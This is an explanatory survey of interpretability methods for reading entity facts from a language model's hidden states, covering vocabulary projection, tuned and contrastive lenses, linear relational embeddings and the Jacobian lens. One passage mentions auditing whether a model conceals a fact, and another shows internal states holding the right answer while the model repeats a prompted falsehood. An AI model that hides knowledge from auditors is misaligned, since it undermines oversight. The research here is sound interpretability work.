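# Reading facts about an entity from a language model's hidden states: vocabulary projection, patching and self-description

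## What a hidden state at an entity's name is, and what reading a fact from it could mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given "The currency of Spain is", it puts a high probability on "euro". That word isn't in the prompt, so the fact must come from the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training. Researchers have traced part of this recall to an early stage, when the model processes the name "Spain" and the vector of numbers it holds at that word comes to carry facts about the country. Since about 2020, they have developed several ways to turn such a vector back into words using the model's own components. They multiply it by the matrix that normally produces the model's output, copy it into a second prompt and let the model continue from there, or train a model to answer questions about it. Any such procedure is a *readout*. When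 a readout of the vector at "Spain" returns "euro", the fact may have been in the vector, but the word could also have come from somewhere else.

### From text to hidden states

The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common name may be a single token, while others break up: Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, give the example of "Eiffel tower", which becomes "Eif", "fel" and "tower". A lookup table supplies a starting vector for each token, its embedding. A stack of layers then updates that vector, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL and 28 in GPT-J, two older open models on which much of this work rests. The vector at one token after one layer is a *hidden state*. Leaving out some rescaling steps, each layer changes it by addition:

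h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the state after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is what the layer's attention part adds, and m(ℓ) is what its multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*, and all components read from it and write to it.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention head computes a weight for every position up to the current one and adds a weighted mix of their transformed states to the stream. The MLP works on each token separately, with two matrix multiplications and a nonlinear function between them. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the common picture of the MLP as a memory, in which the first matrix detects a pattern and the second writes the associated content into the stream.

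To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final state at the last position by the *unembedding matrix*. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), this matrix has one column for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. An intermediate state has the same length as a final one, so it is mathematically possible to multiply it by the unembedding matrix too.

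In these models, the state at a token depends only on that token and the text before it. The state at "Spain" is therefore the same in "Spain borders Portugal" as in "Spain pays its bills in", and if it carries "euro", it does so before the text mentions money. In "The currency of Spain is", the relation comes before the name, so attention can bring it into the state at "Spain". *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) gives the model each sentence twice and takes the state from the second mention, where the whole sentence is available.

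### Triples, and the last token of a name

Studies of factual recall represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Spain, currency, euro). The object is the *attribute*. The *entity state* is the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name, at a given layer.

The practice of reading at that token goes back largely to an experiment in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). They first ran GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose right continuation is "Seattle". In a second run they added enough noise to the embeddings of the subject's name to damage the prediction. In a third they kept the noise but restored a single hidden state to its value from the first run. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only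 the state at the last token of the name, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) adds a structural reason for reading there, which is that only the last token of a name can attend to all the others.

The entity state is a good but incomplete record of which entity the text mentioned. Morand and colleagues tested how much of the name it keeps, using a standard collection of sentences with labelled names, in which 87% of the names take two or more tokens. For each layer, they trained a small prompt vector that makes the model write out the name from the entity state alone. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, compared with at most 9% of random three-token sequences, so the ability is specific to names, or at least to meaningful units. The figure for names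 rose to 93% when the model could also attend to the original sentence, and the researchers conclude that the last token does not, in general, store the whole name. Exact matching is a harsh measure, since it counts "New York City" as a failure for "NYC".

Geva and colleagues set out the usual account of recall. In this account, the early and middle layers add many attributes to the entity state, and attention in later layers then extracts the one attribute needed to complete the prompt and carries it to the position where the model must produce the answer. The evidence for the first step comes mainly from projecting the state into the vocabulary.

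Model families differ in which layers contribute most to recalling a fact, though the entity state remains the place to look for it either way. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that GPT and LLaMA models fit the earlier account, in which MLP layers contribute most at the last token of the name. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the earliest attention layers contribute more. The evidence for this difference is somewhat mixed, because cutting out those attention layers using Meng and colleagues' method made hardly any difference, and the effect held up only when the experimenters set the layers' output to zero.

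### Trained probes

The older way to find out what a hidden state contains is to train a probe, which *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines as a classifier that predicts some property from a model's intermediate representations. To probe for currencies, a researcher would collect the entity states of many countries, label each with its currency, fit a classifier, and test it on countries left out of the fitting. The simplest classifier is linear; it multiplies the state by a matrix of weights, adds a constant and picks the highest score. High accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from the state, but not that the model uses it, because the classifier is separate from the model and is fitted without using the model's own predictions. A flexible probe may also memorise its training data. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang, whose method Belinkov reviews, train a second probe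 on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real one. The difference, called selectivity, tends to be high for linear probes and low for nonlinear ones. Probes for facts about entities have a further limitation, because a classifier can return only labels it met in training. Only Japan uses the yen, so a probe fitted without Japan can't give the right answer for it. Readouts that return words have a practical advantage here because they can choose from the whole vocabulary.

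### The relations dataset

Most comparisons of readouts use the same collection of facts, which Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) assembled for their study *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. It has 47 relations in four groups. Each relation has a list of subject–object pairs and a prompt template with a slot for the subject, such as "The capital city of {} is" or "{} plays the sport of".

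| Group | Relations | Pairs | Pairs GPT-J answers correctly | An example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 26 | 9,696 | 4,652 | country and currency |
| Commonsense | 8 | 374 | 219 | fruit and outside colour |
| Linguistic | 6 | 806 | 507 | adjective and antonym |
| Bias | 7 | 213 | 96 | occupation and gender |

Six of the factual relations come from Wikidata, an open database, and the rest from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built. The relations differ greatly in size, with 994 pairs for a person and their mother but only 30 for a country and its currency. GPT-J gets an average of 19.4 currency pairs right, apparently out of 22, since the other eight serve as worked examples in the prompt. A percentage for currencies is therefore based on about twenty countries, so a different result for one country changes it by about five points.

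Hernandez and colleagues evaluate each model only on the pairs it answers correctly when prompted, which removes about half of the collection for GPT-J. This filter suits their purpose of describing how a model retrieves facts it can state. But tests on such data cannot show whether a readout can reveal facts that the model could not state.

Scoring also varies between papers. Hernandez and colleagues compare only the first token of the answer. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work on patching and on models trained to describe hidden states. It uses six of the factual relations, including currency, lets the model write up to 20 tokens, and counts the output as correct if the answer appears anywhere in it. Accuracy figures from the two kinds of study are not comparable, even for the same relation.

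### Three ways to get "euro"

Suppose a researcher takes the entity state of "Spain" from a middle layer, applies a readout, and gets "euro". The model that produced the state is the *inspected model*, and the model that turns the state into text is the *decoding model*. They may be the same model.

One possibility is that the attribute is in the state. The layers below have added something to the vector that marks the euro, and a fixed, simple operation finds it there, just as the same operation finds the yen in the state of "Japan". The word "simple" matters a great deal. Belinkov notes that training a probe amounts to estimating the mutual information between a property z and a state h, that is, how far knowledge of h reduces uncertainty about z:

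I(z; h) = H(z) − H(z | h)

If the state identifies the country, and the country has one currency, the remaining uncertainty about the currency, H(z | h), is zero. This is already true of the embedding of "Spain", before any layer has run, because anyone with a table of the world's currencies could decode "euro" from it. Zero uncertainty therefore doesn't show that the model has recalled anything. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) distinguishes between a property that can be computed from a representation and one that the representation encodes. To claim that the state encodes "euro", a researcher has to restrict the readout, for example to a linear map that also works for countries it was not fitted on.

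A weaker possibility is that the state and the inspected model's later layers are together enough to produce the attribute. Hernandez and colleagues write this computation as o = F(s, c), where s is the entity state, c is the context that expresses the relation, and o is the final state from which the model predicts the object. F covers everything that happens in between, and some of the fact may be stored in its weights. Geva and colleagues looked at cases where attention delivers the right attribute to the final position. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found an attention head whose weights alone link a token of the subject to the attribute. This test is approximate, since it applies the heads to token embeddings and not to enriched states. With such a head, the entity state might need to convey little more than "Spain", in which case the model would have the fact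 but the vector would hold only part of it.

Alternatively, the decoding model may have recognised the name and supplied the attribute itself. Li and colleagues give the example of asking which country a person called Alice comes from. The decoding model may find the answer in the inspected model's state, or it may recover only the input text from the state and then answer from what it learned about Alice in its own training. Both routes can produce the same answer. Li and colleagues call information *privileged* only if a researcher can get it by inspecting internal states and cannot get it by prompting the model, so an answer that needs only the name is not privileged. The results of Morand and colleagues show that the decoding model could be working from the name alone even when the name is long, and a one-token name like "Spain" leaves hardly anything to reconstruct.

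Using one model in both roles changes the problem but does not remove it. If a researcher takes the embedding of "Spain", before any layer has processed it, and inserts it at the bottom of the model in place of the x in "The currency of x is", the effect is the same as typing the word. The model will answer "euro", but all the recall will have happened in the second run. A state from a middle layer is already partly enriched, but if the researcher inserts it low in the stack, it passes through the enriching layers again, and they can add what was missing. The answer does reflect the inspected model's knowledge, since there is only one model, but it is weak evidence of what the state contained before it was inserted.

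### What this means for "the model knows"

The model gives the right answer when prompted for the facts in the filtered relations dataset, so we don't need a readout to establish that it knows them in this ordinary sense. A readout can add information about the layer at which a fact becomes available and the form it takes there.

How a readout is interpreted matters more when a model's answers and its internal states might disagree. For example, a model might answer "peseta", Spain's currency before the euro, while a readout of its entity state gives "euro". If the state contains the attribute, the model retrieved the current currency but its later layers failed to use it. If the state is only enough for those layers to produce "euro" under some other prompt, the model can give the right answer, and the wording of the question may be the problem. If the decoding model supplied "euro", the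 readout shows only that the inspected model had processed the word "Spain". This last case could badly mislead an auditor checking whether a model has lost a dangerous fact or is concealing it, because a decoding model that has the fact would report it even from the states of a model that never had it.

A trained probe avoids that error because a linear classifier fitted on entity states has no general knowledge of countries to draw on, only its training labels. This is a good reason to compare the other readouts against one. But a probe still doesn't measure what a model knows. Barez and colleagues count it as a misuse of probes to conclude from low accuracy that a property is not encoded, or from high accuracy that the model uses it. A probe might find the euro in the state of "Spain" even though every later layer ignores it. Ruling that out requires changing the state and checking whether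 the model's answer changes.

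## Projecting the entity state straight into the vocabulary

The most direct readout treats the entity state as if it were a final state: the researcher multiplies it by the unembedding matrix and sees which words score highest. This is *vocabulary projection*. In its plainest form, the *logit lens*, the researcher makes no allowance for the layer that the state came from:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

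W_U is the unembedding matrix, written here with one row per token, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies to its final state before the output. The *logits* are the scores that go into the softmax.

Suppose hidden states have two numbers, the vocabulary has four tokens, and the state at "Spain" is h = (2, 1). If we leave out the normalisation, a token's logit is the dot product of the state with that token's row of the unembedding matrix. The row for "euro" is (1, 1), so its logit is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3.

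| Token | Row of W_U | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | (2, 0) | 4 | 0.70 |
| euro | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.26 |
| the | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.035 |
| yen | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.005 |

The output lists a capital and a currency together without marking which relation each belongs to. The order depends on the length of each token's row as well as its direction. The state is closer in direction to the row for "euro" than to the row for "Madrid" (cosines 0.95 and 0.89), but "Madrid" comes first because its row is longer. In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) warns of the same effect in real models, where a token can top the list even though the state is only weakly aligned with it.

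The logit lens comes from nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post about GPT-2. An intermediate state multiplied by W_U won't necessarily make sense, because a model could compute the same function while rotating its states at every layer. The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 might not rotate them. Each layer adds to its input, which tends to keep the coordinates the same, and the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. In the largest GPT-2, the earliest layers gave nonsense or words of roughly the right kind, and later layers settled on the model's final prediction, often well before the last layer. After "GPT-3, an", for example, some intermediate layers gave "enormous" and "massive". These readings were all guesses at the next word. Reading facts about an entity is a different use of the method, because a fact about Spain,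 such as its currency, the euro, is seldom the word that follows "Spain".

### The attributes rate

Geva and colleagues noticed that the projection of an entity state often contains words connected with the entity. For "Iron Man", GPT-2 at layer 40 gave "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark", among others. To count such words, they defined a measure called the *attributes rate*. For each subject s, they first built a list A_s of related tokens. They retrieved 100 paragraphs from the English Wikipedia with the name as the search query, and kept those that contained the name as written, in the text or in a title, which left 50 to 60 per subject. They then split the paragraphs into tokens and removed duplicates, common words and tokens of fewer than three characters. The lists came to about 1,150 tokens per subject for GPT-2 and 1,070 for GPT-J. With T as the 50 tokens that score highest in the projection,

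attributes rate = |T ∩ A_s| / |T|

They measured this at every layer on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts per model that the model completed correctly. They did so at four positions: the first and last tokens of the name, the token after the name, and the end of the prompt. At the last token of the name, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, and from the middle layers on it was well above the rate at the other positions. A list covers about 2% of the vocabulary, so 50 tokens drawn at random would include about one hit.

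Some of these words are available before any layer has run. When Geva and colleagues projected the average embedding of a name's tokens, the rate was 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. When they used only the best-performing token of the name, the rates were 19.3% and 28.6%. The layers therefore add a good deal, but the fairest baseline for a name with one informative token is closer to 20% than to zero.

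The last token of a short name may also hold less of the information about the entity. Choe and colleagues repeated their tracing experiments with 100 sentences whose subjects were single tokens. In all the models, restoring the state at the word right after the subject had a larger effect on the answer than in the original experiments. They suggest that a model can gather facts over several tokens when the name is long, but with a one-token name like "Spain", some of this happens at the next word.

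The attributes rate counts words that turn up in the same paragraphs as the entity, whether or not they are correct answers. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", and a Wikipedia paragraph that mentions all four would make all four count as hits. Geva and colleagues also checked where the model's answer ranked in the projection of the entity state, using cases where that answer was the top token of an attention update to the end of the prompt. Its average rank was 999.5 out of about 50,000. A few very low placings could inflate this average, and some answers were probably in the top 50, but the answer was generally in the top few per cent rather than at the top of the list. For "Spain", then, the projection gives a large set of Spanish and European words in which "euro" may be some way down.

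*From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) applies the same ratio to keywords from specialist fields to estimate how much a model knows about each field. The ratio suits this purpose because it measures topical relatedness. The paper removes common words and short tokens from the projection before taking the top-ranked tokens. This filtering can only raise the ratio, so percentages from different studies may not be comparable.

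### Whose attributes, and which layers supply them

High rates could partly reflect words that would count as matches for almost anyone. In GPT-J, "National" and "career" were among the top tokens for both the American footballer Joe Montana and the ice hockey player Mark Messier, and many biographies contain both words. Geva and colleagues compared layers and positions, which doesn't rule this out. A better check is to score one entity's state against another entity's word list.

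Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran such a check on five models in *The Intrusion Pathway*. They projected what each MLP layer adds at the last token of the name, and subtracted the score for another entity's words from the score for the entity's own. They left the correct answer to the prompt out of the word lists, so their measure too concerns associated words. At the best layer, the difference was positive in every model, which supports the claim that MLPs write entity-specific content. But with words from Wikipedia, it was 0.329 in Qwen2.5-7B and only 0.040 in GPT-2 XL, the model in which Geva and colleagues had found rates near 50%. These single-layer score differences can't be converted into an attributes rate, and small additions may build up over GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. Still, the result makes it likely that some of GPT-2 XL's 50% consists of words that other entities would share.

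To find out where the related words come from, Geva and colleagues set the MLP updates at the last token of the name to zero for ten consecutive layers, then measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2. They repeated the test with the attention updates. Cancelling early MLP updates cut the rate by about 88% on average, while cancelling attention updates cut it by less than 30%. They concluded that the related words come mostly from the early MLPs.

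This shows that a state full of related words depends on the early MLPs, but not that those layers supply the words. An early layer might only establish which entity the name refers to, and later layers might need that result before they can add the words. Kukreja and colleagues make a similar point about their own version of the experiment. Cancelling early MLP updates at the subject lowered the logit of the correct answer by 3.1 to 5.5, but the cancelled updates contained much besides the associations they had measured. In four of their five models, the entity-specific words were clearest in the last third of the layers. Either the words arrive late, or they are present earlier in a form that the logit lens can't detect.

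Geva and colleagues did find evidence that the enrichment matters to the model's answer. When they fed the later attention layers the subject's states from an earlier layer, as if enrichment had stopped there, attention extracted the right answer up to 50% less often.

### What the plain projection misses

According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the logit lens assumes that an intermediate layer already stores a concept along the direction it will have at the output. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption by comparing the covariance of hidden states at different layers. The covariances differed more the further apart the layers were, often with a sharp change at the end of the network. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M,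 the top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers, so a researcher applying the lens at "Spain" would mostly get "Spain" back.

Belrose and colleagues also measured the lens's bias towards certain words. A word that the lens favours whatever the text is poor evidence about any particular entity. They averaged the lens's probabilities over a large amount of text and compared them with the averages for the model's real output. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. On the same measure, the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

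This affects the main result on the attributes rate, because a rising curve could mean that the facts arrive gradually or that the projection gradually becomes more accurate. Geva and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that the rate is low at the embeddings and still rising in the last few layers, where the projection is more reliable. This is fairly convincing for the embeddings and the last layers, especially in GPT-2, which uses the same matrix for input and output, so the projection should also work at the embeddings. It is less convincing for the layers in between, where we would like to know when "euro" becomes available.

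Near the top of the model, a different difficulty arises because the final state at "Spain" is used to predict the word after "Spain". nostalgebraist described the model as having to turn a representation of one token into a prediction of the next by the last layer, dropping whatever doesn't serve that prediction. In Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, Tuomi projected the state at "Japan" in "The capital of Japan" and found that "is" ranked first in the late layers. Some of the words in Geva and colleagues' lists may also be next-word predictions. The list for "Iron Man" begins with "3" and "2", which one would expect after the title of a film with sequels, and the list for Mark Messier includes "Jr" and "Sr". A word like "Marvel" could be a stored association, a plausible next word, or both, and the projection doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

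The method is also limited to single tokens. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", which a tokeniser may cut into several pieces. Geva and colleagues accept the first piece of an answer, such as "Wash" for "Washington". *Silent Dissent* (2026), which tests whether agents that give in to a majority still represent their original premise, uses a more careful procedure for entities in a chain of reasoning. It drops words like "University" from a name, takes the first token of each remaining content word, and counts a hit if any of these tokens is among the top 100. It then subtracts the hit rate for an unrelated control entity. A hit on the first piece of a name still doesn't establish that the hidden state encodes the rest of the name.

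For all these reasons, a missing word is weak evidence. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, notes that later layers may overwrite the top-ranked token, and that information on which the model relies may never reach the top of the list. Tuomi puts a number on the second problem. With a vocabulary of V tokens and states of d numbers, even a random state will line up with some token by chance. Tuomi's threshold for standing out from this background depends on the quantity L = 2 ln(2V). The share of the state's squared length that lies along the token's direction has to be greater than

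L / (d + L)

In Phi-2, this is 0.89%. A state could have many components weaker than this that are useful to later layers but not visible in the projection.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy for the change of coordinates is the *tuned lens*. For each layer ℓ, they fit a matrix A and a vector b that translate the state into the form the output expects:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A(ℓ) h + b(ℓ)))

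If A is the identity matrix and b is zero, this is the logit lens. Fitting A and b requires no labels. The researchers run the model on ordinary text and adjust A and b to bring the lens's probabilities at every position as close as possible to those of the model's final layer, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which instead sets A to an average derivative of the later layers.

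The tuned lens does better than the logit lens at the kind of prediction it is trained for. *Darkness Visible* (2026) measures how often each lens's top token is the actual next token, using 204,800 tokens and a twelve-layer model. At the sixth layer, the tuned lens was right 16.2% of the time and the logit lens 8.6%. By the last layer, both reached 39.0%. The tuned lens also makes some content readable at earlier layers. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a model arrives at "worst" after an earlier "best". With the logit lens, the relevant components were readable only from layer 9, and earlier readings were noise. With the tuned lens, they were readable from layer 3, and one component at layer 5 read as "opposite", an intermediate step towards the answer.

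For facts about an entity, though, the training goal is the wrong one. In "Spain borders Portugal", the lens is trained at "Spain" to match the model's prediction of the next word, so it scores well if it returns "borders", "is" or "and". Making "euro" visible doesn't improve the score, and it lowers the score if "euro" takes probability away from a likelier continuation. A sufficiently good translator may also work out the final prediction from an early state before the model does. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, note the known problem that trained lenses can "skip ahead" past intermediate representations. Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, kept the plain lens partly because they wanted the model's interim hypotheses rather than a better match to its final output.

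The tuned lens is less likely than a trained probe to learn facts that the model lacks, because it is trained to match the model's own outputs. A probe fitted on a table of currencies might learn such facts from the table, but it is trained to predict the currency itself, which the tuned lens is not.

### Subtracting a second state

Tuomi removes what two states have in common, without changing the coordinates. *Contrastive projection* runs the model on two closely matched prompts, subtracts one hidden state from the other at the same position, and multiplies the difference by the unembedding matrix. In the toy example, let the state at "Japan" be (−2, 1). The word "the" then has a logit of 1 for both countries. The difference, Spain minus Japan, is (4, 0), which gives 8 for "Madrid", 4 for "euro", 0 for "the" and −4 for "yen". The shared logit for "the" cancels, and the sign of each other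 value shows which country the word belongs to.

In Phi-2, the plain projection gives much the same function words after "The hot dog was" as after "The cold dog was". Projecting the difference between the two states gives "delicious" and "flavor" in one direction and "grooming" in the other. Tuomi notes that researchers already subtract states this way to obtain vectors for steering a model's behaviour. The choice of pair matters a great deal, and Tuomi advises placing the contrast several tokens into the text, ending both prompts on the same token, and choosing prompts that lead to the same next word, so that subtraction also cancels the next-word prediction.

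In an example that follows the last of these rules, Tuomi compared the state at "Japan" in "The capital of Japan" with that in "The currency of Japan". One side of the difference gave words such as "capitals" and "city", and the other gave "currencies" and "denomination". One token later, at "is", the two sides gave names of capitals, including "Tokyo", and names of currencies, including "yen". So the entity state reflected the relation mentioned earlier in the prompt, but the answer became readable only at the next position. "Yen" could still have been present at "Japan", because both prompts are about Japan and a fact present in both states would cancel. Testing for it would require comparing two countries under the same relation.

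Tuomi's comparison of real and invented people is closer to that design, although the reading comes from the end of the prompt rather than from the name. Tuomi compared a sentence about what Nikola Tesla invented with the same sentence about Ludvig von Vogelkirche, an invented person. Tesla's side of the comparison gave "alternating" and "electric", while the other side gave only pieces of the name, such as "Vog" and "von". The model had completed both sentences confidently. The contrast held when Tuomi used an invented name with as many tokens as the real one. However, the pairs are hand-made, and Tuomi chose the published cases as the most illustrative of several hundred readings.

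Two of Tuomi's checks help show how far the projected words can be trusted. In the first, a linear probe trained on food words and animal words classified the "dog" of "hot dog" as food in all three models, with a probability of at least 0.99. Contrastive projection at the same position ranked a food word first in Phi-2, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B the best food word ranked 60th, and averaging over five different contrasts raised it only to 20th. The probe was more sensitive, but it needs labels and can test only one distinction. In the second check, Tuomi read four contrasts in five copies of a small Pythia model that differed only in their random starting weights. The top ten words hardly overlapped between copies (0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet in all 20 cases the difference favoured the expected concept over its opposite. The particular word at the top of a projection may therefore depend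 more on the training run than on what the model represents. Choosing the relevant words in advance and comparing their scores is safer.

### Names of several tokens

Even with these corrections, the projection can't return "Eiffel Tower", because it only scores single tokens. Morand and colleagues get past this limit with the prompt vectors they trained to make a model write out a name. They insert the entity state where an embedding would normally go, and the model generates as many tokens as the name requires. This task, which they call *entity mention reconstruction*, succeeds most often with states from the middle layers. Success depends more on how often the name appears in training text than on how many tokens it has.

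That frequency effect is a reason for caution, because a model can complete a name from a fragment if the name appeared many times in its training data. One of their baselines gives an idea of how much this contributes. From the embedding of a name's last token alone, which contains no information about the earlier tokens, Phi-2 still wrote out 33% of names correctly. Only about 13% of the names are single tokens, so the model must have supplied the missing part for roughly another 20%. From the average of all the token embeddings, it wrote out 51% correctly, with occasional errors of order such as "YALIT" for "ITALY". From the last-token state in the middle layers, it wrote out up to 64% correctly, so that state does contain much of the name, in the right order.

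The method can also produce names that don't appear in the text. Given "The City of Lights iconic landmark", it produced "Paris" at "City of Lights" and "Eiffel Tower" at "landmark". These outputs identify entities but don't give facts about them. To get facts, Morand and colleagues had to add a supervised step, in which they fitted a linear map on 50 landmark-country pairs. They then applied the map to the states of other landmarks and had the model write out the result, which was exactly right in 74% of cases. Averaging the states of all the tokens in a name made the country harder to recover, although it had made the name easier.

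## Reading the entity state through a linear approximation of the later layers

Morand and colleagues fitted their map from landmarks to countries on labelled pairs. A researcher can also get such a map from the model itself by differentiating it. The layers above the entity state compute a complicated function of that state, and its derivative is a matrix. If we replace the later layers with this matrix and then apply the unembedding matrix as usual, we get a ranked list of words, as with the logit lens, but one that approximates the effect of the later layers. Methods of this kind differ mainly in which derivatives they average.

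### A map for one relation

Hernandez and colleagues approximate the computation o = F(s, c), from the entity state s in context c to the final state o, for one relation at a time. Near the state s₀ of a reference subject, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b, where b = F(s₀, c) − Ws₀

W is the Jacobian of F at s₀, the matrix of derivatives of each number in o with respect to each number in s. The expansion is reliable close to s₀. The state at "Spain" may be a long way from the state at "Japan", though, so one W and one b can serve a whole relation only if F is nearly linear across its subjects. Hernandez and colleagues average W and b over eight reference subjects, multiply W by a constant β, and call the result a *linear relational embedding* (LRE):

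LRE(s) = βWs + b

The LRE needs β because the derivatives underestimate how much the final state changes from one subject to another. The actual change was about 2.5 times the predicted change for an athlete's sport and 4.2 times for a country's capital. This would happen if F is fairly flat around each subject and steep between subjects. In GPT-J, increasing β from 1 to 2.25 raised the average agreement between the LRE and the model from 43% to 59%.

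The toy example from the previous section shows what each term does. Suppose that for currency, W halves the first number of the state and drops the second, and that b = (0, 3). With β = 1, the state at "Spain", (2, 1), becomes (1, 3). This scores 4 for "euro", 3 for "the", and 2 for both "Madrid" and "yen". The state at "Japan", (−2, 1), becomes (−1, 3), and "yen" scores highest with 4. The constant b alone gives 3 to each currency and 0 to "Madrid", so it raises currencies above capitals, and the term that depends on the subject determines which currency scores highest. If β is too large, this term outweighs the constant. At β = 4, the state at "Spain" becomes (4, 3), and "Madrid" scores 8 to 7 for "euro".

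In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a real model, the open model OLMo-3-7B. They split the LREs for a country's capital and its largest city into constant and subject terms, then recombined them, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The constant term alone never produced the right city. The constant from the capital LRE, combined with the subject term from the largest-city LRE, named 12 of the 22 capitals, as many as the intact capital LRE did. So the constant carries most of the information about which relation is being asked about. The model answered all 22 correctly, while some of the LRE's errors were cities associated with the country in another way, such as "Paris" for Morocco and "Geneva" for Switzerland.

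### Faithfulness to the model

Hernandez and colleagues judge an LRE by its *faithfulness*, the share of new subjects for which its top token matches the model's. An LRE that reproduces the model's mistakes therefore counts as faithful. In GPT-J, faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the 47 relations. It was 88% for a country's capital, 58% for its currency, 7% for a person's father and 6% for a company's chief executive.

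Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts that GPT-J answers correctly, so low faithfulness doesn't mean that the model lacks the facts. They take the low scores to mean that the model decodes some relations non-linearly. Another explanation is that a linear map exists but eight derivatives are too few to find it. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) supports this for some facts. With more data per relation and a map fitted directly to the answers' output vectors, it found linear encoding where the Jacobian method had reported none. At the best layer, the mean reciprocal rank of the answer (1 if it always comes first, 0.5 if it always comes second) was 0.69 for facts about people and 0.58 for companies. However, a map fitted this way is close to a trained probe, so it loses the advantage of being derived from the model alone.

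Faithfulness can also depend on how the relation is worded. Hernandez and colleagues found that wording had little effect, with faithfulness between 84% and 87% across four phrasings of the question about capitals. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which a linear classifier on the subject's state must reproduce the model's probabilities for a set of answers. On that test, linearity varied with the model, the layer and the phrasing.

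A faithful LRE supports the claim that the entity state and a linear version of the later layers are together enough to produce the attribute. It does not show that the attribute is already in the entity state, even if it works for countries outside the reference set. W summarises everything the later layers do, and a matrix can itself store associations, for example by sending the direction for "Spain" to the direction for "euro". This matters for the capital and currency LREs in GPT-J because they start from layer 3 of 28, before most of the layers that are supposed to enrich the state. The first few layers do contribute something, since LREs that started from the embedding were much less faithful.

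The maps are also less specific than their names suggest. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. They found that the maps extract broad properties that several relations share, such as the country that a capital city or a dish belongs to.

### The attribute lens

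A researcher who has an LRE for a relation can apply it to any hidden state, not only those of the test subjects. Hernandez and colleagues call this the *attribute lens*. When GPT-J processes "Bill Bradley was a", for example, a lens for sports gives "basketball" and a lens for universities gives "Princeton", both correct for the former senator. Unlike the logit lens, the attribute lens identifies which relation the word belongs to, and unlike a classifier, it can return any token.

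Hernandez and colleagues used the linear approximation on prompts designed to make GPT-J repeat a falsehood. One kind of prompt states twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then begins the sentence a third time. Another states it once and adds an instruction to repeat it exactly. Each kind had 11,891 prompts, all about facts that the model gets right without the distraction.

| | Right answer first | Right answer in top three |
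|---|---|---|
| Model, after repetition | 2% | 41% |
| Attribute lens, after repetition | 54% | 71% |
| Model, after instruction | 3% | 25% |
| Attribute lens, after instruction | 63% | 78% |

The lens reads the state at the last mention of the subject, "England". Its success means that this state can usually still produce "London", and that the falsehood changes the model's answer later in the computation. As with any LRE, the state doesn't have to contain the word "London", since a state that identifies England could be enough. The top-three column shows that the right answer often still ranked near the top of the model's own output.

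### The Jacobian lens

An LRE requires the researcher to decide in advance which relation to ask about. The *Jacobian lens* of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, does away with the relation. To build it for a layer ℓ, the researchers run the model on a thousand passages of general text, each 128 tokens long. For each position t in a passage, they calculate how a small change in the state h(ℓ, t) would change the final state at the same position and at every later position t′. Each pair of positions gives one Jacobian. They then average over all pairs and all passages:

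J(ℓ) = E[ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ], over passages, t, and t′ ≥ t

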